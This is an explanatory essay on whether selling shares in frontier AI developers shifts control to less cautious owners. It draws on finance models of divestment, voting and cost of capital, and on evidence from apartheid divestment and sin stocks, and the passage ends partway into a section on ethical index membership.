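# Does divesting from AI developers hand control to less cautious owners?

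## The claim, and how shares, votes and company money work

Divestment means selling an investment, or refusing to buy it, because of what the company does. Opponents of apartheid asked investors to divest from companies that did business in South Africa, and other campaigns have targeted tobacco, arms and fossil fuels. People who fear that advanced AI could do serious harm now face the same choice about frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, and about the suppliers that sell them chips, computing capacity and data centres.

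One objection to selling shares in a company is that someone else buys them, and if the buyer cares less about the harm than the seller did, control shifts towards people who will ask less of the company. *Does divestment work?*, a December 2021 essay on climate investing, describes the general version, in which assets pass to less scrupulous owners. With AI, the worry is about a less cautious owner, meaning one who would accept weaker safety measures than the seller would, given the same power. Whether selling gives such owners more control depends on what a sale transfers.

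### One share, sold once

Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO) priced at $83 a share. It set aside up to 20% of the shares for private individuals, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Suppose one of these individuals bought a single share, had second thoughts about AI risk, and sold it when trading opened on the Nasdaq exchange. The opening price was $111.50, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026).

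The buyer pays the seller $111.50, which is $28.50 more than the seller paid for the share. Anthropic gets none of this money, and its number of outstanding shares stays the same. The buyer now has the claim on any future dividends and whatever vote the share carries, which the buyer can use at the next shareholders' meeting.

Trade in existing shares is the secondary market, and every sale there needs a buyer. Investors as a group therefore cannot leave a company by selling to one another; they can only change places. (A company can buy back its own shares. Nobody then votes them, and each remaining shareholder's vote weighs slightly more.)

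The primary market, where a company sells new shares or bonds, is different because the money goes to the company. Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company sold roughly 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, and existing shareholders sold the rest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. At $83 each, that comes to about $79 billion for Anthropic before fees and about $2 billion for the earlier shareholders. Staying out of the IPO therefore meant declining to give Anthropic money, whereas an investor who sold shares the next morning received money from another investor.

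People often confuse trading a share with financing a corporation. Dollars & Sense's *Leveraging Financial Markets for Social Justice* criticizes this confusion and ranks intervention in financial markets as the least effective tactic open to activists. Loans are a form of financing. A bank that lends to a company gives it cash in return for interest, usually without getting a vote. If the bank refuses, the company has to find another lender, but the same shareholders keep their votes.

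### Why the share price can still matter to the company

A sale on the secondary market can affect the company indirectly by raising its cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors to raise money. Suppose investors expect a company to pay $10 a year on each share for ever. They will pay $125 a share if they want a return of 8% a year, but only $100 if they want 10%. New shares can't sell for more than identical existing ones, so to raise $1 billion the company must issue 10 million shares at $100 instead of 8 million at $125. Its existing owners give up more of the company for the same cash. The higher cost of capital also makes some projects not worth building, such as a data centre that earns 9% a year, which would add value at 8% but lose it at 10%.

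In the price channel, enough investors sell that the remaining buyers want a discount to hold the extra shares. The share price falls, raising money costs the company more, and it builds less. Any of these effects can be tiny. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, the strategy works only if it materially changes the cost of capital. A lower share price may hardly affect a company with plenty of cash from its customers, at least until it wants to issue shares or pay its staff in them.

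### What a vote can decide

At the IPO price Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. Our investor owns one of them, and even a fund with $1 billion of the stock would own less than 0.07% of the company. These are minority stakes, whose owners cannot decide anything alone but may tip a close vote or help build a coalition. A control stake is large enough, or carries enough votes, for its owner to decide what the company does. That usually takes more than half the votes, but a smaller block can be enough when the other owners are scattered and many do not vote.

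A company can issue several classes of shares with different voting and economic rights, so an owner's voting power need not match the money they have invested. Suppose a company has 900 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and 100 million special shares with ten votes each, all held by the founders. The founders hold a tenth of the shares but cast 1,000 million of the 1,900 million votes, about 53%. The other owners could sell all their shares to anyone, and the founders would still win any ordinary vote. Some shares carry no vote at all. Several large AI companies have unusual arrangements of this sort, which can matter more than the number of shares an investor holds.

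Many investors never cast the votes attached to their savings. They own units in a fund, the fund owns the shares, and the fund's manager votes. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) describes how mutual funds concentrate voting power in a few asset managers who know little about what their individual clients want. Someone who sells an index fund (a fund that holds every company on a list such as the S&P 500) because it includes AI companies therefore gives up no vote.

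Shareholders elect directors, which can change who runs a company. They can also propose policies, but in the United States these proposals are generally advisory, so even a majority vote does not bind the corporation, as the magazine shado mag explains. A large vote may still embarrass a board into acting.

### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is trying to influence an organisation by leaving it, and voice is trying to influence it from inside. For an investor, exit means divestment, while voice covers votes, talks with management and board seats. Investors use the term engagement for voice exercised through meetings, letters, shareholder proposals and votes. An investor can also hold the shares and hope for the best, which is neither exit nor voice.

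Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, as Justin Fox recounts in The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*. The railways performed badly even though competition from trucks should have forced them to improve. Hirschman argued that the customers most likely to complain, businesses with cargo to ship, had switched to trucks, and that the managers did not much mind the lost revenue because the state owned and subsidised the railways. He saw a similar danger in schools when the parents who care most about quality move their children elsewhere.

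The objection to divesting from AI is similar, in that the cautious shareholders leave and the complaints stop. But the comparison is imperfect, because a shareholder who sells takes no money from the company, while a shipper who leaves the railway does take money away from it. The shareholder, unlike the shipper, is also always replaced, and the new owner may be indifferent, equally cautious or more cautious.

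Hirschman observed that investors who dislike a company's management tend to follow the "Wall Street rule" and sell, and he cited a manual that blamed this habit for keeping bad managers in place. He thought investors sell mainly because it is convenient, since so many other shares are available that few people bother to fight. He offered no formula for the right mix of exit and voice, and the two can overlap. In *The “Wall Street Walk” and Shareholder Activism*, Admati and Pfleiderer (2009) found in a formal model that a large shareholder's credible threat to sell can itself restrain managers.

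### What must be true for selling to hand over control

The claim that divestment passes control to less cautious owners bundles together four conditions, and it fails if any one of them does:

1. The sale moves votes from the seller to someone else.
2. Those votes could decide something.
3. The seller would have used them for caution.
4. The buyer would use them differently.

A sale transfers no votes if the share carries none, or if the same fund manager casts them before and after. Votes that do transfer may not affect the outcome, because a founder holds a majority or the board is free to ignore the result. The seller may not have used the votes to press for caution. Many people who worry about AI have never filled in a proxy form (the paper or web page shareholders use to vote without attending), and an investor who always sides with management removes no pressure by selling. A buyer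 who privately cares less about AI risk makes no difference unless he or she votes or presses the company differently on a matter where that affects the result. The same conditions apply to influence through access rather than votes, such as a director's seat or a private conversation with the chief executive.

This shift in votes is separate from the effect of selling on the share price, which can slow the company down by raising its cost of capital. When eager buyers take the shares at the existing price, the votes still change hands but the cost of capital stays the same. If selling does lower the price, the same sale may both slow the company and reduce cautious shareholders' share of the votes. Over time, people who buy at a discount also earn more than the people who sold. Davies and Van Wesep (2015), in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, conclude from this that successful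 divesters control a shrinking share of wealth, so their effect on prices fades.

### Sell, stay, or stop worrying about it

Some people would sell their shares in AI developers. *Analyzing divestment*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), argues that the first dollar of divestment from a harmful company is extremely effective and costs the investor little. The reasoning behind such arguments is that an investor with a well-spread portfolio loses almost nothing by holding slightly less of one company, while whoever buys the shares takes on more of that company's risk than they would like and so wants a lower price. In an interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano compared selling shares in livestock companies with eating fewer animal products. He thought divestment probably achieved more per dollar, though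 he had not done the analysis carefully. Others care less about price than about the statement a sale makes. *Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023) defends divestment as a form of disapproval that brings an investor's actions into line with their words. In *Should I divest from AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI risk, one participant wanted a stronger push for divestment because members' index funds together put millions of dollars into Microsoft, Google and Nvidia shares. Selling also removes a conflict of interest, since someone who profits when AI companies grow has a reason to play down the danger.

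Others would keep their stakes and press the companies to change. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind and Anthropic because he thought the technology was a threat. He told Semafor in April 2023 that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). The objection to divestment rests on the same reasoning, since a cautious investor who leaves would make room for an indifferent one. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, and argued for a board seat for someone he trusted to represent his concerns. He also worried that one more AI company might speed up the race, and by the time of the interview he believed the plan had failed. Owners of publicly traded shares have less influence, but they can file shareholder proposals. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A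 Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (2025) lists proposals on subjects including privacy, copyright, energy use, human rights and board oversight. An investor has to own shares to file one, so anyone who sells out completely loses this option.

A third group thinks the choice makes little or no difference. In the same LessWrong discussion, a participant passed on an argument from the economist James Miller that if worried investors push a share price down, investors who care only about profit will buy until it recovers. On this view, selling has no lasting effect on the price and a small holder's vote would not decide anything either, so what matters is what the investor does with the money. A commenter in *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, a 2023 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the choice depends on who will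 be shorter of cash when it counts. If it is the people working on AI safety, the commenter reasoned, investors should buy technology shares so that there is more to spend on safety if AI takes off. They should perhaps sell, even at a loss, if it is the technology companies.

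## What economic models predict when some investors refuse to hold a company

Investors who care only about profit want a discount for taking on more of one company's risk. The argument that they will buy until the share price recovers leaves this out. Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner calculated how large the discount would be and how companies would respond to it in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001), the first formal model of divestment.

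### How many investors have to refuse

In one model, some firms use a clean technology and others a polluting one. Green investors refuse to hold polluters, while neutral investors look only at risk and return. A polluter can pay a fixed cost to become acceptable to green investors, and it will do so if its share price would rise by more than the cost.

*The Effect of Tax financed Subsidies on Corporate Behaviour and Green Investment* (Schirnhofer, 2010), a thesis that Zechner supervised, sets out the equations and numbers behind the original example. Half of the firms pollute. A share in either kind of firm pays out 10 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the payout varies around its average) of 10. The payouts of clean and polluting firms have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 would mean that they always move together. Reform costs a polluter 0.5 a share. If no investor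 refuses to hold any of the shares, every share is priced at 9.25 in the model, which is less than 10 because the payout is risky.

If a quarter of investors turn green, the other three quarters have to hold all the polluting shares, and they will do so only at a price of 9.125. A polluter that reformed could sell its shares at 9.625, because green investors have had only one kind of firm to choose from and will pay for variety. The difference of 0.5 just covers the cost of reform, so the first polluter reforms when green investors reach 25%. With fewer green investors than that, polluters pay more for capital but don't reform. Reform spreads slowly after the first polluter changes, and the model predicts that only one polluter in six will reform when half of all investors are green.

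The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. It rises to about 60% if reform costs twice as much, or if only a quarter of firms pollute instead of half, since a small group of shunned companies adds little risk to anyone's portfolio. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner thought that realistic inputs required more than 20% of investors to be green, at a time when green investors held at most 10% of funds. Their model also fixes the number of firms, so a higher cost of capital can push a polluter to reform but cannot stop it from growing. Whether divestment would slow the growth of AI companies depends on how far it raises their cost of capital.

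### A formula with three inputs

Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, which the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in 2025, estimate that rise from three facts: how much of investors' wealth refuses to hold the targeted companies, how much of the stock market those companies make up, and how closely their returns follow everyone else's. In slightly simplified notation, their approximation is:

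**rise in cost of capital ≈ P × T × R/(1 − R) × (1 − C²)**

R is the share of wealth held by investors who refuse to own the targeted companies, T is those companies' share of the market, and C is the correlation between their returns and those of the rest of the market. P is the market risk premium, the extra annual return investors expect from shares over a safe asset. Berk and van Binsbergen set it at 6%, its historical level. The result is the increase in the targeted companies' cost of capital relative to that of other companies.

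Suppose the targeted companies make up 27% of the market (T) and 2% of investors, by wealth, refuse to hold them (R). Before anyone refuses, each investor keeps 27% of their share portfolio in these companies. Afterwards, the other 98% of investors have to hold all of the companies' shares, which takes up 27/98 of their portfolios, or about 27.55%. The extra 0.55 percentage points is the T × R/(1 − R) in the formula.

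The remaining investors do not bear the whole risk of this extra holding, because they can sell some of their clean shares to the refusers, who want more of them. Since clean and targeted shares mostly rise and fall together, holding fewer clean shares offsets much of the risk of holding more targeted ones. Berk and van Binsbergen measured a correlation of 0.93 over five years. At that correlation, C² is 0.86, so only about 14% of the variance of the targeted shares remains. Investors demand 6% a year for bearing the risk of the whole market, so for 0.55% of it, with 86% of the risk hedged away, they demand about 0.0045% more, or less than half a basis point.

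The 2% in this example is the share of mutual fund assets held in ESG funds, which select companies on environmental, social and governance criteria. Industry groups representing such investors claim shares of up to about 33%, which would raise the formula's result to 10.6 basis points. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, Berk gave slightly lower results of 0.35 basis points for the observed share and 8 for the industry estimate. He also said that a rise of one percentage point would require at least 86% of investors to refuse to hold the company, while the formula gives 82% with the inputs above.

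These results differ from those of the 2001 model, in which a quarter of investors raised the polluters' cost of capital from 8.1% to 9.6%. The two models use much the same mathematics, and most of the difference comes from their inputs. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner assumed that half the market was off limits and that the correlation was 0.5, which leaves three quarters of the variance unhedged instead of 14%. The formula's result for another industry therefore depends on how large that industry is and how differently its shares behave.

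### AI as a target

AI developers and their suppliers include some of the most valuable companies in the world, while tobacco companies make up a very small share of the market. Assume for illustration that the AI group makes up 40% of the US stock market and that its returns have a correlation of 0.8 with the rest. The 40% figure depends heavily on whether all of a company like Microsoft or Google counts as AI. For a tobacco-sized target, assume 1% of the market and the same correlation, to isolate the effect of size.

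| Target | Share of market | Correlation | Rise if 2% refuse | Rise if 10% refuse | Rise if 33% refuse | Refusers needed for one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco-sized industry | 1% | 0.8 | 0.04 bp | 0.2 bp | 1 bp | 98% |
| Berk and van Binsbergen's "dirty" companies | 27% | 0.93 | 0.4 bp | 2.4 bp | 11 bp | 82% |
| AI developers and suppliers | 40% | 0.8 | 1.8 bp | 9.6 bp | 43 bp | 54% |

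(bp = basis points)

A campaign against AI would therefore raise the cost of capital forty times as much as an equally supported campaign against an industry the size of tobacco, but the effect would still be small unless the campaign were enormous. The share in the earlier example pays $10 a year forever and costs $125 when investors want an 8% return. Its price would fall by about 28 cents if 2% of investors refused to hold AI companies, and by about $1.50 if 10% refused.

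Two features of AI companies push these numbers up. The short formula assumes that the targeted shares are no more volatile than the market, but AI shares may well be. If they are one and a half times as volatile, the results in the last row rise by a factor of 2.25 (the square of 1.5), to 4, 22 and 96 basis points, and a refusal by about a third of investors could add a full percentage point to the required return. The second feature is growth, because a small change in the required return affects today's price more when most of a company's profits lie far in the future. A 9.6 basis point rise lowers a share's value by about 3% if its payments grow by 5% a year, compared with 1.2% if they stay flat.

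Boycotting one company worth 2% of the market would have a twentieth of the effect of boycotting the whole AI group, if the correlation and volatility were the same for both.

Refusing to hold a larger target also costs the investor more. Under the same assumptions, and with AI shares as volatile as other shares, an investor who gives up the entire AI group loses diversification worth about 0.19 percentage points of return a year. For the tobacco-sized group, the loss is around 0.0001 percentage points. The investor's cost grows roughly with the square of the target's size, while the effect on the cost of capital grows only in proportion to it. Christiano's argument about the first dollar of divestment still holds, since selling a little of a large holding costs almost nothing, but it does not apply to selling everything.

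### What if buyers are less eager than the formula assumes?

Everything so far assumes that the remaining investors notice a small discount and respond to it. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen doubt that real investors do this. Their paper *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021) estimates that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the value of the stock market by about $5. They attribute this to the many funds whose mandates fix how much they keep in shares, and to index funds, which buy and sell when money comes in or goes out, whatever the price. With so few investors free to take the other side of a trade, the price has to move a long way to attract them.

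That estimate is for the market as a whole, but most people who divest from AI would presumably buy other shares. The effect of switching should be smaller, because investors can substitute one company's shares for another's. In estimates for single companies, selling 1% of the shares lowers the price by about 1%.

Suppose this held for AI companies as a group. If 10% of investors sold their AI shares, the $125 share would fall to $112.50 and the cost of capital would rise from 8% to about 8.9%, an increase of 89 basis points, compared with 9.6 under the formula. If 2% sold, the increase would be 16 basis points instead of 1.8. In this example, inelastic demand therefore makes divestment raise the cost of capital about nine times as much.

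If those 2% of investors bought bonds with the money, they would withdraw 0.8% of the value of the whole stock market. If each dollar withdrawn lowers the market's value by five dollars, all shares would fall by about 4%, including those of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

Berk and van Binsbergen's numbers are probably too low, then, but it is hard to say by how much. The size of the error depends largely on how long the discount lasts. If other buyers erase it within a few months, it raises costs only for a company that issues shares in those months, whereas a data centre has to earn its return over many years. When Berk and van Binsbergen looked at companies that joined or left an ethical share index, they could not detect an effect on the cost of capital.

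On either view, the required scale would be hard to reach. Berk and van Binsbergen put the value of the US stock market at about $50 trillion in 2021, so 2% of it was $1 trillion. The LessWrong participant who wanted a stronger push for divestment was discussing amounts in the millions of dollars.

### Buying control instead

Berk agrees that selling shares gives influence to owners who care less. The buyers, he told Stanford Graduate School of Business, are "the people least likely to care about social and environmental issues." He wants concerned investors to buy shares in the worst companies and use the votes. By his count, about 18% of US stocks have never been bought by an ESG mutual fund. Far fewer than 18% of investors could take control of those companies, because control requires only a majority of the votes, and often less.

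This argument is very strong for a small industry. Half the shares of companies that make up 1% of the market cost 0.5% of all stock market wealth, while a boycott would need 98% of investors to add one percentage point to the cost of capital. The comparison is closer for AI. Half the shares of the assumed AI group would cost 20% of all stock market wealth, while a boycott would need 54% of investors, or about a third if AI shares are more volatile. Buying in is still cheaper, but no group of safety-minded investors could do it alone. At companies whose founders hold special voting shares, no amount of buying on the stock exchange would give investors control.

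Concerned investors do not need to buy a majority, however, if enough of the existing shareholders already agree with them.

### Why a slightly altruistic shareholder votes for the clean choice

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compare selling shares with voting in a model where shareholders can order a company to clean up. Their example is DuPont, which in 1984 released a toxic chemical called PFOA into the Ohio River instead of burning it. Burning it would have cost the company $19 million, while releasing it caused $350 million of harm, both in 1984 dollars.

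Imagine that the shareholders had voted on this. Each of them compares a personal loss with the net benefit to everyone else, and gives the second some weight between zero (pure selfishness) and one (other people's money counts as much as one's own). The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so burning the chemical would have cost them $3.8 million. Other people would have gained about $335 million after subtracting the other shareholders' losses. The family would have voted to pollute if it valued a dollar to others at less than about one cent. (This is a hypothetical calculation, as Broccardo and colleagues stress. They have no evidence that the family had any part in the decision.)

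An investor with $500,000 spread over the whole US stock market owns about one hundred-millionth of every company, so burning the chemical would cost them 19 cents. Anyone willing to give up that much to spare the world $331 million in net harm votes to burn it. If most shareholders are even slightly altruistic, the vote to burn it passes.

The same holds if they vote on every company at once, because the benefits grow along with the losses. But people who mind each additional dollar of loss more than the last may then vote for less than they should.

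A vote works so well here because it spreads the cost over all the shareholders, including those who voted against, much as a tax would. An investor who divests gives up the more profitable shares alone, and selfish investors undo part of the effect by buying them. If every firm faced DuPont's choice, and nobody valued a dollar of benefit to others at more than about four cents, then in the model's only stable outcome nobody would divest and no firm would clean up. To divest, a shareholder would have to be willing to give up 19 cents for a social gain of only $4.70.

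The finding also reverses the usual view of large shareholders, whom economists tend to welcome because they have a reason to monitor management. When a company harms outsiders, large shareholders and managers with many stock options have the most to lose if the harm stops. An AI founder with most of his or her fortune in the company is in the Bronfmans' position to an even greater degree.

### When most shareholders are selfish

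If 60% of investors instead give no weight to other people's welfare, they will vote against cleaning up any firm and always outvote the 40% who care. Refusing to hold dirty firms can then work better than voting, because it does not need a majority.

Suppose cleaning up a firm costs half of what investors expect to earn for bearing its risk. If the caring 40% all hold only clean firms, 28% of firms clean up in the model, compared with none under the vote. The figure is below 40% because the discount on dirty shares attracts selfish buyers. If 10% of investors refuse to hold dirty firms, 5.5% of firms clean up.

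With DuPont's costs and harms, the caring investors would have to value a dollar to others at about six cents or more to keep refusing once all 40% were doing it. If nobody else were refusing, an investor would have to value it at about eight cents to start. Between six and eight cents, it would be stable for all of them to refuse or for none of them to. In that range, a public commitment by one large investor could lead the rest to refuse too.

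Refusing to hold shares can also go wrong in a way that voting does not. Investors may force a firm to make a change that costs more than the harm it prevents, because each seller weighs their own loss from selling against the harm avoided and ignores what the change costs others. And once firms have cleaned up, the investors who refused to hold dirty shares are tempted to buy them because they are more profitable, so firms that expect this won't clean up.

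### Votes that bind, and takeovers that undo them

All of this assumes that a majority can order the company to act. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2022), in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, point out that shareholders currently have no such vote on whether a firm is clean or dirty. If the vote were only advisory, a board could ignore the altruistic majority and keep releasing PFOA. Broccardo and colleagues themselves say voice is not feasible when one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook, or when the company is private.

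The model also assumes that everyone knows how large the harm is, which is not true of AI. DuPont's shareholders have a figure for the harm, $350 million, but some AI shareholders expect enormous harm while others expect none. A diversified investor who thinks the risk is imaginary will vote against an expensive safety measure out of altruism. Some of the less cautious owners may therefore care about other people as much as the sellers do.

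A takeover could also undo a binding vote. Suppose DuPont's shareholders had ordered the company to burn the chemical, and its market value had fallen by $19 million. A purely selfish bidder could offer them $9 million more than the company was now worth, start polluting again, and keep the other $10 million. The bidder announces that anyone who doesn't sell now will have to sell later at a lower price. Small shareholders know that their own shares will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds, so their best choice is to sell, even if they would have voted against the bid. Broccardo and colleagues call the result an "amoral drift". The reverse doesn't work well, because a caring bidder has to pay the full price of a polluting company and then bear the whole cost of the clean-up.

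Here selling does hand control to a less cautious owner, because everyone sells to the same bidder at once. Thousands of separate sales to different buyers would not produce such an owner. Broccardo and colleagues add that court decisions and poison pills (rules that let a board dilute an unwanted bidder's stake) now make it hard to take over a US company against the will of the majority.

### Holding the best firm in a bad industry

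Besides refusing a whole industry or voting as a shareholder in it, an investor can refuse most of the industry and hold the companies that behave better, an approach called tilting. Edmans and colleagues argue that refusing the whole industry gives companies no reason to improve, because an oil company that invests in renewable energy is still an oil company and the investor still won't hold it. They compare such a policy to paying a manager a flat salary.

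In one model, a large investor announces a strategy, and the manager of a harmful firm then decides whether to take a corrective action that lowers both the harm and the firm's value. A promise to buy shares if the manager acts raises the share price, which the manager cares about. This encourages the manager to act, but it also lets the firm raise more money and grow.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a firm does one unit of harm for each unit of size, and grows to 100 if an investor shuns it or 110 if the investor buys in. If buying in leads to an action that cuts harm per unit by 20%, total harm is 88 instead of 100, so the investor should buy in. If the action cuts it by only 5%, total harm is 104.5, and the investor should stay away. The break-even cut is about 9%. Edmans and colleagues therefore think that shunning suits industries like controversial weapons, where the product itself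 is harmful, while fossil fuel companies have more room to change.

Whether it helps to invest only in the more careful AI developers depends on which danger the investor is worried about. Companies can reduce the danger from careless testing or weak security, so an investor could hold only developers that, for example, let independent evaluators examine their models before release. But if building more capable models is itself the danger, the most careful developer is like a responsible maker of cluster bombs, and helping it grow may do more harm than its precautions prevent.

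The promise also has to be believable. Once the manager has acted, an investor who cares only about reducing harm has no reason to buy, since buying would only help the firm grow. The manager can foresee this and does nothing. An investor who also wants to make money will buy anyway, because nervous shareholders will sell at a price that leaves the buyer a profit. In their most recent summary, Edmans and colleagues say that reform happens only when the investor's social concern is intermediate. An investor mandate that commits the fund in advance could make the promise believable, as could clients who would leave if the fund broke its word.

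Better disclosure helps in the 2024 version of the paper, because the investor can reward an action without promising to buy as many shares. In the later summary, it can backfire, because the share price then reflects the cost of the reform more fully and the manager has less reason to undertake it. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) finds that tilting can be constructive when investors aim it at the intensive margin of sustainability, or how much a given firm improves.

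Buyers who care only about profit weaken both strategies. When Edmans and colleagues add a large trader of this kind to their model, the trader buys half of the shares the responsible investor leaves. This weakens outright refusal more, because refusal leaves more shares to buy.

### New money with conditions attached

An investor who supplies new money can ask the company for something in return. Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp study this case in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*. As Edmans and colleagues describe it, the responsible investor accepts a financial loss on a bond that requires the company to use a clean technology. The company agrees to the condition because the money is cheap.

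A hypothetical AI developer wants to borrow $100 million for a data centre. Ordinary lenders charge 8%, or $8 million a year. A safety-minded lender offers 5.5% if the developer maintains security measures that cost $2 million a year. The developer accepts because its total cost would be $7.5 million a year. The lender gives up $2.5 million a year in interest in exchange for the security measures.

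If the same lender had refused to lend, the developer would have borrowed at 8% from someone else and skipped the measures. Oehmke and Opp deliberately build this into their model by assuming that profit-minded investors do not mind risk and will supply any amount at the going rate, so refusing to invest has no effect. That assumption is extreme, and the opposite of Gabaix and Koijen's inelastic markets. Augustin Landier and Stefano Lovo make the less extreme assumption that a company may have trouble finding another backer. A fund can then invest on the condition that the company reduces harm, and the company may agree because it cannot be sure of an alternative. Edmans and colleagues report that in this model, too, an unconditional refusal to invest has no effect unless the fund is very large.

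Both sides must be able to write the condition into a contract beforehand. A requirement to install particular filters qualifies, but a promise not to build anything dangerous does not, and an outside lender may not know what to ask for until a developer has already gone wrong. A lender can also spend money on promises that the company would have kept anyway. Edmans and colleagues cite work by Daniel Green and Benjamin Roth suggesting that investors who buy into companies that do good may achieve little, because they displace ordinary investors who would have put up the money. Someone who funds a cautious AI developer that already has plenty of willing backers faces the same difficulty, unless they secure a safeguard that the others would not have asked for.

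## Measured effects on share prices and borrowing costs

If 10% of investors refused to hold AI companies, those companies' cost of capital would rise by about 10 basis points, according to Berk and van Binsbergen's formula. The rise would be about 90 basis points if prices react as strongly as estimates for single companies suggest. Past cases in which investors refused to hold shares or banks refused to lend offer some evidence on which figure is closer.

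### The South African boycott

By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had divested over apartheid, according to *Does divestment work?*. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, checked whether such pressure had moved share prices. They looked at announcements of new laws and shareholder campaigns against companies in South Africa, and at companies' announcements that they were pulling out.

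Teoh and her colleagues used an event study. In this method, the researcher estimates how a share would normally have moved on the day of an announcement, given what the whole market did, and attributes the rest of the movement to the news. If the market rises by 1% and a company that usually follows it falls by 1%, the researcher attributes a 2% fall to the news. Their study found little discernible effect on the value of banks and corporations with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets.

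They attributed this to how little business the companies did in South Africa. A carmaker that earned 1% of its profits there would lose about 1% of its value if it had to give them all up, and a share can move that much on an ordinary day. But this explanation covers only the cost of leaving the country. An investor who sells the carmaker's shares because of its South African plant is selling a stake in the whole company, so the selling pressure isn't limited to the value of that plant. If that pressure also had no visible effect, either investors sold too little to matter or other people readily bought what they sold.

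Teoh and her colleagues suggested that the boycott may have had no visible effect on prices because it mainly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries". The price data alone cannot confirm that explanation. Such a shift would be close to what people fear from divestment in AI.

The carmaker could also easily end the campaign by closing one small branch, an option that a company that only develops AI doesn't have.

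### Alcohol, tobacco and gambling

Some investors have avoided alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies for decades, so any discount on these "sin stocks" has had time to build up. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) identified 193 such companies on the US stock market between 1926 and 2006. Its main tests start in 1965, the year after the US Surgeon General's committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. They compare the companies with businesses that sell similar products and services without the stigma, such as food, soft drinks, entertainment, restaurants and hotels.

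The sin stocks earned 26 basis points a month more than the comparison group, or about 3% a year, after an adjustment for the overall market and three other patterns known to predict returns. A second method, which compared individual companies, gave 29 basis points a month. Because tobacco shareholders may have been lucky in court, Hong and Kacperczyk also left tobacco out and still found a gap of 21 basis points a month, or 2.5% a year. They found a similar gap in Canada and seven European markets, though the statistical evidence there was weaker.

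Sin stocks were also 15–20% cheaper than those of similar companies, relative to measures such as book value (the value of a company's assets minus its debts, as recorded in its accounts). Hong and Kacperczyk calculated that a discount of that size implies an extra return of about 2% a year.

If shunning caused all of the price discount and extra return that Hong and Kacperczyk measured for sin stocks, divestment is far more powerful than Berk and van Binsbergen think. About 12% of professionally managed assets in the United States were socially screened in 2001. If that share of investors refused to hold an industry worth 2.5% of the market, Berk and van Binsbergen's formula implies that the return investors require would rise by less than one basis point, compared with the 200 or more that Hong and Kacperczyk measured. Even if selling 1% of a company's shares lowered its price by 1%, shunning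 would explain only a quarter to a third of the discount. Institutions held about 23% of the shares of sin companies and 28% of those of comparable companies, and that gap of five percentage points would lower the price by 5%.

So something else probably contributed. Hong and Kacperczyk mention lawsuits. Investors want compensation for the risk that a court will order a company to pay enormous damages, and Hong and Kacperczyk think shunning makes this worse because fewer shareholders share the risk.

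Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, proposed the simpler explanation that sin companies are good businesses. They used US returns from July 1963 to December 2016 for alcohol, tobacco and weapons, and added gambling in shorter samples for the United States, Europe, Japan and the world. In the long US sample, sin stocks beat the market by 0.47% a month after adjusting for how strongly they move with it. The advantage remained after further adjustments for company size, price relative to book value, and recent performance.

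The higher return on sin stocks disappeared once researchers accounted for two patterns that Eugene Fama and Kenneth French added to their standard model of returns in 2015. Shares of companies that are highly profitable or invest cautiously tend to earn more than other shares, and sin companies often have both traits. In Europe the remaining advantage turned slightly negative, and in Japan it had never been statistically significant. Swedroe's *Sin Stocks Are Profitable* describes a separate test by Richey, in which the same two additions cut an advantage of 2.5–2.9% a year to 0.1%.

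This makes it hard to attribute the high returns to shunning, because profitable companies that nobody objects to have earned them too. It doesn't quite prove that shunning has no effect. A boycott that lowered a profitable company's share price would produce high profits at a low price, the same combination that is linked to high returns in the profitability pattern. Blitz and Fabozzi found that sin stocks could not explain the returns of profitable companies in general, but sin stocks make up only 2.5% of the market, so they could hardly be expected to. Hong and Kacperczyk's price comparison still showed a discount after accounting for each company's return on equity (its profit relative to shareholders' money). Shunning may cause some of that discount, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from that of the fear of lawsuits.

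A higher cost of capital, whatever its cause, did not eliminate these industries. Hong and Kacperczyk found that the number of sin companies on the stock market rose from 26 in 1965 to 116 in 1997, mostly because American states had begun to legalise casinos, and then fell to 56 by 2006.

### Joining and leaving an ethical index

Berk and van Binsbergen studied companies whose ethical status changed, to avoid comparing different kinds of business. The FTSE4Good USA index lists companies with strong environmental, social and governance practices. It had 491 members, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. If ethical investors affect prices, a company's cost of capital should fall when it joins the index and rise when it leaves.

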